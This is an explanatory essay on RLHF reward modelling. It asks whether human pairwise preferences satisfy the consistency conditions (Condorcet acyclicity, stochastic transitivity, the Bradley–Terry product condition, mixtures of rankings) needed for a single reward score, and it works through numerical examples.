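# Are human preference data consistent enough for a single reward score?

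## How human comparisons become a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for qualities that no computer program can check. A program can check a sum or run tests on a piece of code, but nobody can write a test for which of two poems is better. People can still say which poem they prefer, and they usually find that easier than writing a good one. Lambert (2025) traces the method's roots in economics, philosophy and control theory in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

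Companies still use this method. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 partly to follow "human preference and safety signals", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human preference data among the material for the model's later training. Companies publish little about this data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and outsiders do not know how the latest models mix human judgements with judgements by other AI models.

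Most versions of the method turn the judgements into one number per output, which works only if the judgements are consistent. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three numbers can match these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Whether real judgements form such cycles, and how often, is an empirical question, but asking it precisely requires knowing how developers make the score.

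### From a choice to a number

A reward score is built from comparisons, in which a person called an annotator judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. The annotator picks the polite response, and the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one become a row in the dataset.

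Annotation forms often ask how much better one response is, as well as which one is better. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. Lambert explains that developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. The remaining label is purely relative. Both responses may be wrong, in which case the label records only that the annotator thought one was less bad.

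From these rows the developer fits a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Nobody tells the network what the number should be. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which is mathematically equivalent to the Elo ratings of chess, links the numbers to the choices. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

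P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula is easier to work with in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, because the natural logarithm of the odds equals r(A) − r(B).

Three responses are enough to fit the model by hand. Suppose many annotators compare each pair, with these results:

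| Pair | Win rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 7/3 | 0.8473 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 3/2 | 0.4055 |
| A over C | 0.778 | 7/2 | 1.2528 |

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so we can set r(C) to 0. The second row then gives r(B) = 0.4055, and the first gives r(A) = 0.4055 + 0.8473 = 1.2528. These steps don't use the third row, so it serves as a check. The scores predict log-odds of 1.2528 for A against C, which matches the annotators' choices. If they had preferred A to C only 65% of the time, the log-odds would have been 0.619, and no three scores would have reproduced all three rates, even though A, B, C would still be a sensible order.

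Real reward models never get such a tidy table. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with chatbot arenas, websites where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. One arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, over 26,000 per model on average. In a typical training dataset each response appears in one comparison and never again. The network has to carry information from one response to another through features they share, such as politeness or length. (The same sparseness limits which datasets could ever reveal a cycle.)

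Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. In the second case, the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the total penalty is about as low as the network can make it. This happens even when the comparisons are inconsistent with one another, so the existence of a trained reward model is not evidence that they were consistent.

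### Training towards high scores

The AI model now writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the AI model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Without a constraint, the AI model would drift towards whatever text scores highest, including odd text that the reward model scores too highly. The usual objective is therefore the average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, generally the AI model as it was before this stage. A constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

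*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the exact solution to this problem. The ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β). If the reference model writes the three responses above equally often, then with β = 0.5 the trained model writes A 79% of the time, B 15% and C 6%. With β = 0.1 it writes A more than 99.9% of the time, even though three in ten annotators preferred B to A. So the size of a score difference matters a good deal, and a weaker penalty increases its effect.

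Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, does not use a separate reward model. It inverts the solution to recover the scores from the trained model's probabilities, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt, so the developer can fit the AI model's probabilities directly to the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO keeps the step from pairwise preferences to individual scores, so any problem with that step also affects DPO.

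### What a score takes for granted

Zeng and colleagues begin from two properties of a preference. A preference is complete if it ranks any two responses one way or the other. It is transitive if, whenever it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. A reward function represents the preference if it assigns the higher number to the preferred response in every pair.

Completeness in the data is partly a product of the annotation form. An annotator who finds it impossible to compare a warm, vague reply with a cold, exact one must still choose an option, and if the scale has no tie, that choice is recorded as a preference. Transitivity has drawn the most attention of the assumptions. Raheja and Pochhi attribute violations to comparisons in which different attributes dominate, as when accuracy decides between A and B, tone between B and C, and length between C and A.

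The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two responses' scores. There are two common explanations for this. Zeng and colleagues describe a decision maker who perceives each response's true value plus a random error, and so may choose differently next time. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a fixed value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and then always makes the same choice. If the errors or biases follow a suitable bell-shaped distribution (the Gumbel distribution), both explanations lead to the same formula. A win rate of 0.70 could therefore mean that each annotator would choose A 70% of the time, or that 70% of annotators firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B.

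The exact shape of the noise hardly matters here. From win rates of 0.70 and 0.60, Bradley–Terry predicts a win rate of 0.778 for A against C. Assuming normally distributed differences, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone did earlier, gives 0.782. Both predictions depend almost entirely on the assumption that strengths add up along a chain.

The score measures "strength" in the sense of how predictable a choice is, which can differ from how much people care about it. If nearly everyone slightly prefers the reply without a typing error, its score will be much higher. If people split evenly between two replies about abortion, the scores will be almost equal, even if people feel strongly. Sun and colleagues argue that developers could drop the Bradley–Terry model, since a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. The right order is enough when a developer uses the scores to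 pick the best of several responses. The argument is less convincing for training with a penalty, because the size of each gap then affects how often the AI model writes each response, as the example with β showed.

Finally, the formula's only inputs are the prompt and the two responses. It leaves out who the annotator is, when they make the comparison, which response came first, what other responses were on the screen and how the instructions defined "better". A single score therefore assumes that these things make no systematic difference. Context independence is the part of this assumption that covers the other options, the order and the way of asking. Lambert notes that researchers have done very little work on the effect of small interface changes, and gives the example of users who think a model is less intelligent when it answers too quickly.

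John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a single utility function can represent preferences that obey four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Lambert's reasons are that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be intransitive in complex cases, and have many dimensions that a score reduces to one.

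This argument seems hasty in two places. A person can judge responses on many dimensions and still have a single consistent ranking, as long as they always trade accuracy against tone at the same rate. The problem arises when that rate changes from pair to pair. Also, the 1947 theorem concerns choices between gambles, but annotators only compare single responses, so their choices don't test two of its four axioms, continuity and independence. The objections about drift, framing and intransitivity are central, but listing these failures doesn't show how often each one happens.

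### Three questions about consistency

People who say that human preferences are "inconsistent" may have any of three things in mind:

- whether one person's comparisons fit together on one occasion;
- whether that person gives the same answers on other occasions and in other contexts;
- whether the pooled comparisons of many people fit together.

The majority preference places one response above another when more than half of annotators favour it. It can form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle, even when every annotator's own preferences are transitive. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) restate the classic example, the Condorcet paradox, for AI responses in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Suppose one third of annotators rank A above B above C, one third rank B above C above A, and one third rank C above A above B. Then two thirds prefer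 A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

One annotator could produce the same circular totals as three people by holding the first ranking on Monday, the second on Tuesday and the third on Wednesday, even though their choices would be perfectly consistent within each day.

Pooling annotators' preferences can create inconsistency, but it can also remove it. Suppose two annotators rank A above B above C, and a third prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The third annotator's preferences are cyclic. But all three prefer A to B and B to C, and two of the three prefer A to C, so a single score can represent the majority preference.

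Evidence about one of these questions is therefore of little use in answering the others without further assumptions. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that every individual has a strict ranking of the responses, with no cycles. They add that if individuals had cyclic preferences, it would be impossible to align a model with even one person. So their results on how often cycles arise concern disagreement between people, and would need other support if individual annotators' preferences also turned out to be cyclic.

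### What a consistency theorem is

Here, a consistency theorem is a theorem that comparisons meeting a given condition can be represented by a score or ranking. Liu and colleagues prove one such theorem. In their definition, a reward model captures the pooled preference if, whenever more than half of people prefer one response to another, it scores the preferred response higher. They show that when no pair is exactly tied, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preference contains no Condorcet cycle.

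"Represents" can also have a stricter meaning. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) require scores to reproduce the choice probabilities themselves through the Bradley–Terry formula. They prove that such scores exist if and only if each response can be given a positive weight so that, in every compared pair, the ratio of the weights equals the ratio of the two responses' wins. In the worked example, the weights are 7 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. When A beats C only 65% of the time, no such weights exist, although Liu and colleagues' condition still holds. Any claim that preference data are "consistent enough for a score" therefore needs to specify the condition and what the score must reproduce.

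Both theorems establish what follows if comparisons have a certain property, but only data about people can show whether they have it. Statisticians also use "consistent" in a separate sense, to describe an estimator that converges to the true value as data accumulate. Applying that sense to Bradley–Terry scores presupposes that true scores exist.

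## Conditions under which a score can represent comparisons

At a minimum, a score should give response A a higher number than response B whenever more than half of people prefer A to B. This condition depends only on the order of the scores. If majorities rank A above B above C, scores of 3, 2 and 1 satisfy it, and so do scores of 1000, 2 and 1.

### Matching every majority

Liu and colleagues prove, in a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, that when there are no exact ties, a single score can represent the comparisons if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The theorem assumes no particular link between scores and choice probabilities, so a cycle rules out every way of representing the comparisons with one number per response, including the Bradley–Terry model.

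No score can match a cycle of majority preferences of any length, for the same reason that no three numbers can match a cycle of three. If a majority prefers each response in the cycle to the next, the score would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

For the converse, suppose there is no cycle. Start at any response. If some other response beats it, move to that one, and keep going. This walk can never return to a response it has already visited, because that would complete a cycle, and there are only finitely many responses, so it must stop. It stops at a response that nothing beats. Give that response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat the process with the rest, each time giving the new winner a lower score than the last. Now take any pair in which a majority prefers A to B. We can't have set B aside while A was still there to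 beat it, so A left first and has the higher score. (Liu and colleagues prove the existence of an unbeaten response as a lemma. Their proof of the theorem itself arranges the responses in a chain in which each one beats the next.)

Liu and colleagues assume there are no ties, on the grounds that an odd number of annotators can't tie and that a more precise comparison would break any tie. The construction above works with ties too, since it only needs a response that nothing beats, but it may give tied responses different scores. Suppose responses 1 and 2 are tied, a majority prefers 2 to 3, and a majority prefers 3 to 1. Scores of 3 for response 2, 2 for response 3 and 1 for response 1 match both majorities, but the tied responses get the highest and lowest scores. If tied responses must have equal scores, no scores fit these comparisons. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) therefore class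 this pattern as intransitive in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*.

The theorem resembles Arrow's impossibility theorem but addresses a different question. Kenneth Arrow showed that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. Liu and colleagues ask whether a score fits one given set of majorities. A score fits some sets but not others, and the likelihood of a cycle depends on how people's rankings vary.

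### Any cycle contains a cycle of three

When every pair has a majority, any cycle contains three items that form a cycle, so checking every group of three is enough to detect cycles of any length.

The shortest cycle in the majority preference must have three responses. Suppose it had at least four, so that response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on up to response n, which beats 1. If n beats 2, leaving out response 1 gives a shorter cycle. If 2 beats n, responses 1, 2 and n form a cycle of three, which is also shorter. Either case contradicts the assumption that the original cycle was the shortest.

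Checking the 120 triples among ten responses is enough to tell whether any of the more than half a million possible loops of three or more occurs.

The argument depends on the comparison between 2 and n, so it can fail when that comparison is missing or tied. Suppose 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, and nobody has compared 1 with 3 or 2 with 4. These four items form a cycle that contains no circular triple. Training datasets leave out nearly all possible pairs, so finding no circular triples in them is rather weak evidence that there are no cycles.

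### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Majorities discard a lot of information, because a 51% majority counts the same as a 99% one. The conditions known as stochastic transitivity apply to the choice probabilities themselves. Write p12 for the probability that response 1 wins a comparison with response 2, and label three responses so that p12 and p23 are both at least 0.5. Okahara and colleagues define three forms:

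- the weak form requires p13 to be at least 0.5;
- the moderate form requires p13 to be at least as large as the smaller of p12 and p23;
- the strong form requires p13 to be at least as large as the larger of p12 and p23.

A dataset's underlying probabilities meet a given form if every triple meets it. The strong form implies the moderate form, which implies the weak form, but neither implication holds in reverse. With probabilities listed in the order (p12, p23, p13), the triple (0.6, 0.6, 0.55) meets only the weak form. The triple (0.7, 0.6, 0.65) meets the moderate form but not the strong one, since 0.65 lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The triple (0.7, 0.6, 0.75) meets the strong form.

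All three triples rank the responses in the same order, but they differ in how much a person could infer about the comparison of responses 1 and 3 from the other two comparisons.

**The weak form** adds a rule about ties to the no-cycle condition. It holds exactly when some score gives the higher number in every pair to the response with a better than even chance of being preferred, and gives equal numbers when the chances are even. Okahara and colleagues describe it as the weakest condition that guarantees an overall ranking, possibly with ties.

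**The moderate form** also covers preferences stronger than a bare majority. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a family of cut-offs for choice probabilities. At one cut-off, an option counts as inferior only if its rival is more than twice as likely to win, meaning the rival wins over two thirds of the time. Leaving exact ties aside, the moderate form holds when "clearly better than" is transitive at every such cut-off. The triple (0.6, 0.6, 0.55) fails this test. If "clearly better" means winning at least 58% of the time, then 1 is clearly better than 2 and 2 is clearly better than 3, but 1 is not clearly better than 3.

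How could that happen without any confusion about which response is best? One answer is that some pairs are harder to compare than others. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example of a new professor buying a laptop. Choosing between two laptops that differ only in colour is easy, even if neither is much better. Choosing between brands that differ in operating system, speed and storage is hard, so the choice is more random even if one laptop is a good deal better. In this kind of model the probability depends on the difference in value divided by the difficulty of the comparison:

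p12 = F((u1 − u2) / c12)

Here u1 and u2 are the values of the two options, c12 is the difficulty of comparing them, and F is a rising curve such as the one in the Bradley–Terry formula. If difficulty can vary freely from pair to pair, the model is equivalent to the weak form. If difficulty behaves like a distance, so that the difficulty of comparing 1 with 3 is never more than the sum of the difficulties of comparing 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, the model is equivalent to the moderate form. Si's exact statement uses slightly stricter inequalities for cases where some probabilities coincide. For (0.6, 0.6, 0.55), with the Bradley–Terry curve and equal steps in value from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, comparing 1 with 3 has to be about four times as hard as each of the other comparisons, which is more than their sum.

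A score exists in these models, but it is hard to infer more than the order of the responses from the win rates. A win rate of 55% could mean that the two responses are nearly equal or that they are very different and hard to compare.

**The strong form** removes this freedom. Si points out that it is equivalent to a model in which the probability depends only on the two scores. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) state it in the form I think is easiest to remember: a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every possible rival. The triple (0.7, 0.6, 0.65) breaks this rule. A majority prefers response 2 to response 3, but response 2 wins only 30% of its comparisons with response 1, while response 3 wins 35%.

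The form of transitivity that holds affects how much we can learn from limited data. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) considers the case where each pair of items is compared once. Under the strong form, the best possible estimate of all the probabilities is nearly as accurate as under Bradley–Terry, and its average squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items. Under the moderate or weak form, the worst-case error is almost as bad as with no assumption. So knowing only that a ranking exists helps little in estimating the probabilities for individual pairs.

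### The product condition

The triple (0.7, 0.6, 0.75) passes all three tests, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit it, because the last number would have to be 0.778.

Write l12 for the log-odds that response 1 beats response 2, so that l31 is minus l13. The Bradley–Terry model requires

l12 + l23 + l31 = 0

for every triangle of responses. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, which gives the condition its name:

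p12 × p23 × p31 = p21 × p32 × p13

Suppose three annotators each make one of the three comparisons independently. The left side of the equation is the probability that their answers form a circle in one direction (1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1), and the right side is the probability of a circle in the other direction. For the triple (0.7, 0.6, 0.75), these are 0.105 and 0.090. With 0.778 in place of 0.75, both are 0.093. The Bradley–Terry model therefore allows circular answers, nearly 19% of the time in this example, as long as both directions are equally likely.

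Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that a Bradley–Terry score exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses. When annotators have compared every pair, checking triangles is enough. If scores exist, the log-odds around a triangle sum to (r1 − r2) + (r2 − r3) + (r3 − r1) = 0. Conversely, if every triangle sums to zero, we can choose response 3 as a reference, give it a score of 0, and give every other response i the score li3, the log-odds that i is preferred to 3. For any two other responses i and j, the triangle they form with response 3 then gives lij = li3 − lj3, the difference of their scores. When some pairs are missing, longer cycles need checking too, for the same reason as with majority cycles.

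The proof also shows that once the reference has its score, the data determine all the others, so the scores are unique up to adding the same constant to each. A difference of 1 therefore always corresponds to a 73% win rate. Training with a penalty relies on score differences having this fixed meaning.

Preference data can fail the product condition even if no annotator has circular values. Xing considers annotators whose log-odds equal the true difference in value multiplied by the attention they give to that difference. If attention is the same for every pair, the scores are the true values multiplied by a constant, and the condition holds. It can fail if attention varies. For example, if responses 1, 2 and 3 have true values of 2, 1 and 0, annotators may easily see what separates 2 from 3 but mostly miss the subtler advantages of 1. The log-odds might then be 0.4 for 1 over 2, 2.0 for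 2 over 3, and 0.4 for 1 over 3. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the log-odds for 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 sum to 2.0, when the condition requires zero.

Preference data can meet the condition even when the score measures format as well as quality. Xing notes that a general liking for familiar formats or concise answers can add a fixed amount to each response's score. The differences between these amounts sum to zero around every triangle of comparisons, just as differences in quality do, so the score would still reproduce the choices perfectly.

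#### Other curves

The Bradley–Terry curve is only one way to turn score differences into probabilities, and a different curve can fit (0.7, 0.6, 0.75) exactly. If response 1 scores 1 point higher than response 2, and response 2 scores half a point higher than response 3, the triple fits any rising curve that gives 60% for a lead of 0.5, 70% for a lead of 1 and 75% for a lead of 1.5. However, the score differences are then less informative because they depend on a curve that we chose after seeing the data.

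With four items, even this freedom may not be enough. In an example from Shah and colleagues, cars 1 to 4 have fuel economies of 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and are numbered from most to least comfortable. Buyers always choose a car that is at least 10 kilometres per litre more economical than the alternative. Otherwise they choose mostly by comfort, with some randomness. They choose car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, and car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, and they always choose car 2 over car 4.

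Suppose some curve of score differences produced these numbers. Since 6/8 is more than 5/8, the gap between 1 and 2 would have to be larger than the gap between 3 and 4:

r1 − r2 > r3 − r4

Rearranging gives r1 − r3 > r2 − r4, so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. It doesn't, so no curve fits the example, even though the example meets strong stochastic transitivity. Shah and colleagues also prove that, for any number of items from four upwards, some sets of probabilities meet this condition but differ from every model of this kind by at least a fixed average distance.

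The car example seems to me a plausible picture of how people judge AI responses. An annotator might compare style when two answers are about equally accurate, but ignore it when one contains a serious error. That rule can produce a sensible ranking while making the differences between scores meaningless.

### A mixture of orderings

All the conditions so far concern one score for everybody. A different hypothesis is that each choice follows a transitive ranking that varies between people or occasions.

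Smeulders, Regenwetter and Spieksma, in *A Non-Parametric Test of Stochastic Preferences*, give the example of Jane, who often meets a friend for dinner. The friend names two of their three favorite restaurants and Jane picks one. Over a year she chooses pizza over sushi two thirds of the time, sushi over steak two thirds of the time, and steak over pizza two thirds of the time. This cycle isn't irrational, because Jane comes from home, the library or the gym equally often and always picks the nearer restaurant. Ordering the restaurants by distance from each starting point gives the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox, and she follows one of them each evening.

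Choice probabilities form a mixture of orderings if we can give the strict rankings of the responses nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so that the probability of choosing any one response over another equals the total weight of the rankings that place it higher. The weights may describe different people, one person's changing moods, or both.

Si shows how this works with real data from a snack experiment by John Clithero. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. This fails the strong form, which requires at least 84% for the last pair. But four groups reproduce the numbers exactly:

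| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |

Nobody in this imagined population is ever unsure. Most people prefer KitKat to M&M's, but a large minority wants fruit more than any chocolate.

#### The triangle inequality

A mixture can't produce just any probabilities. Suppose 90% of choices favor 1 over 2 and 90% favor 2 over 3. At most 10% of the rankings can disagree with the first preference and at most 10% with the second, so at least 80% contain both. Each of those rankings also puts 1 above 3, which means that p13 must be at least 0.8. In general,

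p12 + p23 − p13 ≤ 1

This is the triangle inequality. It must hold however we label the three responses, so swapping the labels gives a second limit, p13 ≤ p12 + p23.

The inequality neither implies weak stochastic transitivity nor follows from it. Jane's choices have p12 = 2/3, p23 = 2/3 and p13 = 1/3. The left side is exactly 1, so the inequality holds, but the majorities form a cycle. Conversely, the triple (0.9, 0.9, 0.6) gives a clear ranking, but the left side is 1.2, so no mixture of strict rankings can produce it. Explaining it requires something else, such as annotators who find responses 1 and 3 hard to compare.

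The following table collects the examples.

| (p12, p23, p13) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Product condition | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.55) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| (0.7, 0.6, 0.65) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| (0.7, 0.6, 0.75) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| (0.7, 0.6, 0.778) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.6) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
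| (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Because of cases like Jane's, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober recommend in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) that researchers stop using weak stochastic transitivity as a model of transitive individuals. They argue that a violation may only show that preferences vary. I find this convincing for questions about people's minds, but it doesn't help a developer who needs one score. If the pooled majorities are circular, no single score can match them all, even if every annotator is reasonable.

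The directions of the majorities alone can't rule out a mixture of strict rankings. Smeulders and colleagues cite a theorem by David McGarvey that for any pattern of majorities, including any cycle, some population of people with transitive rankings would produce it. The sizes of the majorities can rule out a mixture. Under the triangle inequality, the three majority shares in a three-way cycle can add up to at most 2, so they can't all exceed two thirds. A cycle with three 70% majorities would therefore rule one out.

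Data that no mixture of strict rankings can match could still come from transitive people who make noisy choices. Si shows that if each person meets only the weak form of transitivity, the three probabilities around a cycle can add up to as much as 2.5, which allows cycles with majorities of up to about 83%. In Si's example, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C are (0.65, 0.65, 0.1), which no mixture of strict rankings can match. Two equally common types of people produce them, one with (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and the other with (0.4, 0.9, 0.1). Each type has a consistent ranking but is noisier on some pairs than on others. So "everyone is transitive" is a much weaker claim when it allows for this kind of noise.

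#### More than five responses

For up to five responses, suitable weights exist if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequalities. With five responses there are only 20 inequalities to check. Moderate stochastic transitivity implies all of them, because if p13 is at least as large as the smaller of p12 and p23, then p12 + p23 − p13 can't exceed the larger of p12 and p23. Moderate stochastic transitivity therefore guarantees a mixture for up to five responses.

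With more than five responses, new kinds of inequality appear and the total number grows rapidly. Regenwetter and colleagues give totals of 910 for six responses and 87,472 for seven. For eight, *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) gives a lower bound of 488,602,996. There may be no manageable list that works for every number of responses, because the underlying problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly.

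Si gives an example with seven responses in which conditions on triples don't guarantee that a mixture of rankings can produce the comparison probabilities. Responses one or two places apart in the ranking are almost evenly matched, but when they are three or more places apart, the higher-ranked one almost always wins. The near-even results require the population to split between opposite rankings of nearby responses, while nearly everyone must agree about the distant pairs. With seven responses these requirements conflict, so no mixture exists, even though every triangle inequality and strong stochastic transitivity hold. Equally spaced scores and a curve with a sharp step would reproduce the probabilities, so having a score doesn't guarantee a mixture. A Bradley–Terry score does, because its probabilities can be produced by adding random errors to fixed scores, which gives a ranking on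 each occasion.

Checking for a mixture of rankings is still practical without the full list of inequalities. Smeulders and colleagues start with a few rankings, look for weights that reproduce the data, and then add another ranking that would improve the fit. They repeat this until the fit is exact or no other ranking would improve it. In preliminary trials with 20 items, their program rejected randomly generated probabilities in about 6 seconds on average. Confirming probabilities built from five rankings took about 20 minutes.

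Data that fail the check by fitting no mixture of strict rankings are not automatically evidence of intransitive preferences. The model allows only strict rankings, but preferences can also be transitive when a person is indifferent between options or can't compare them. Regenwetter and colleagues count 120 strict rankings of five options, out of 154,303 transitive relations of all kinds.

### What each condition guarantees

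In this table, the requirements on p13 apply to responses labelled so that p12 and p23 are at least 0.5.

| Condition | Requirement | What it guarantees | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet cycle | No loop of strict majorities | A ranking, and a score that matches every majority | Circular majorities, such as (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | p13 ≥ 0.5 | The same, with equal scores for tied responses | Circular majorities, and ties that conflict with majorities |
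| Moderate stochastic transitivity | p13 ≥ the smaller of p12 and p23 | A ranking, and a score if some pairs may be harder to compare than others | (0.6, 0.6, 0.55) |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | p13 ≥ the larger of p12 and p23 | A score that determines the choice probabilities, but whose differences may mean nothing | (0.7, 0.6, 0.65) |
| One curve for all score differences | p12 = F(r1 − r2) for some rising curve F | A score in which a larger lead never means a lower win rate | The four cars |
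| Product condition | Log-odds sum to zero around every triangle | A Bradley–Terry score with meaningful differences | (0.7, 0.6, 0.75) |
| Mixture of orderings | Weighted strict rankings reproduce every probability | A ranking behind each choice, but no common ranking or score | (0.9, 0.9, 0.6), and three-way cycles with every majority above two thirds |

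## Measuring how far comparisons are from consistent

With enough responses, the conditions in the previous section nearly always fail. A hundred responses form 161,700 triples, and a single circular triple rules out a score that matches every majority. The product condition is stricter, because observed log-odds almost never sum to exactly zero, even when the underlying preferences meet the condition. Because each condition can only hold or fail, it also can't distinguish one cycle of 51% majorities from a dataset that resembles rock-paper-scissors.

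### Counting cycles and reversals

The oldest measures use only the direction of each majority. Kendall's measure is the number of circular triples. Among ten responses, at most 40 of the 120 triples can be circular, and coin flips would produce 30 on average, so we would expect a rate of 25% from majorities with no order. Slater's measure is the smallest number of majorities we would have to reverse to remove every cycle.

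Slater's and Kendall's measures can differ widely. Suppose the comparisons among ten responses fit a ranking perfectly, except that the last response beats the first. Slater's measure is 1, but Kendall's is 8, because each of the eight responses in between forms a circular triple with those two. If the last response beats the eighth instead of the first, both measures are 1.

Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) also point out in *The Network HHD* that Kendall's count needs a result for every pair and that Slater's measure is NP-hard to compute. Neither uses the size of the majorities.

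### Splitting log-odds into scores and cycles

In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced a measure that uses the size of each preference. They draw a graph with a point for each response and a line (an edge) between any two responses that someone has compared. Each edge carries a flow, here the log-odds l12, which changes sign when we reverse the direction.

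The next step is to find the scores whose differences come closest to the flows. "Closest" means that they minimise the sum, over all compared pairs, of

w12 × (l12 − (s1 − s2))²

where s1 and s2 are the scores and the weight w12 is usually the number of comparisons of that pair. This is ordinary least squares, which a computer can solve quickly even for large graphs. When annotators have compared every pair equally often, the solution is very simple: add up a response's log-odds against all the others and divide by the number of responses. (If the flows are win rates minus loss rates instead of log-odds, the same recipe ranks the responses by their Borda scores.)

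If three responses have log-odds of 1 for the first over the second, 1 for the second over the third, and 0.5 for the first over the third, then the first response's score is (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, the second's is 0, and the third's is −0.5.

| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over second | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second over third | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First over third | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
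| Sum of squares | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The remainder is a flow of 0.5 from the first response to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. This cyclic component is the part that no assignment of scores can reproduce. It gives no response an overall advantage, because the flow into each response equals the flow out. The log-odds around the triangle sum to 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and dividing that sum evenly over the three sides gives 0.5 per side.

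The squares in the last row add up because the two parts are orthogonal, like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. One third of the squared size, 0.75 out of 2.25, is therefore cyclic. The scores fit these data poorly, predicting win rates of 62%, 62% and 73% when the actual rates are 73%, 73% and 62%.

Preference data can be compared with exchange rates. If the rates are consistent, a trader who changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars ends up with the original amount. On a logarithmic scale, the rates around the triangle sum to zero, and each currency has a single value. Jiang and colleagues checked the rates among seven currencies and found no cyclic component beyond rounding error. Trading corrects inconsistencies in exchange rates, but annotators' preferences have no such correction.

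Triangle sums also limit how well a reward model can fit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that a weighted average of the squared triangle sums sets a minimum on the extra training penalty of any single score, provided its predictions are no more extreme than the observed win rates. In the Condorcet paradox, where each majority is two thirds, the triangle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The best possible scores are all equal, which gives an average penalty of 0.693 per comparison. A model that reproduced the win rates would get 0.637. (Some researchers therefore add a cyclic part to the Bradley–Terry score, as in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026).)

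### Cycles that run round gaps

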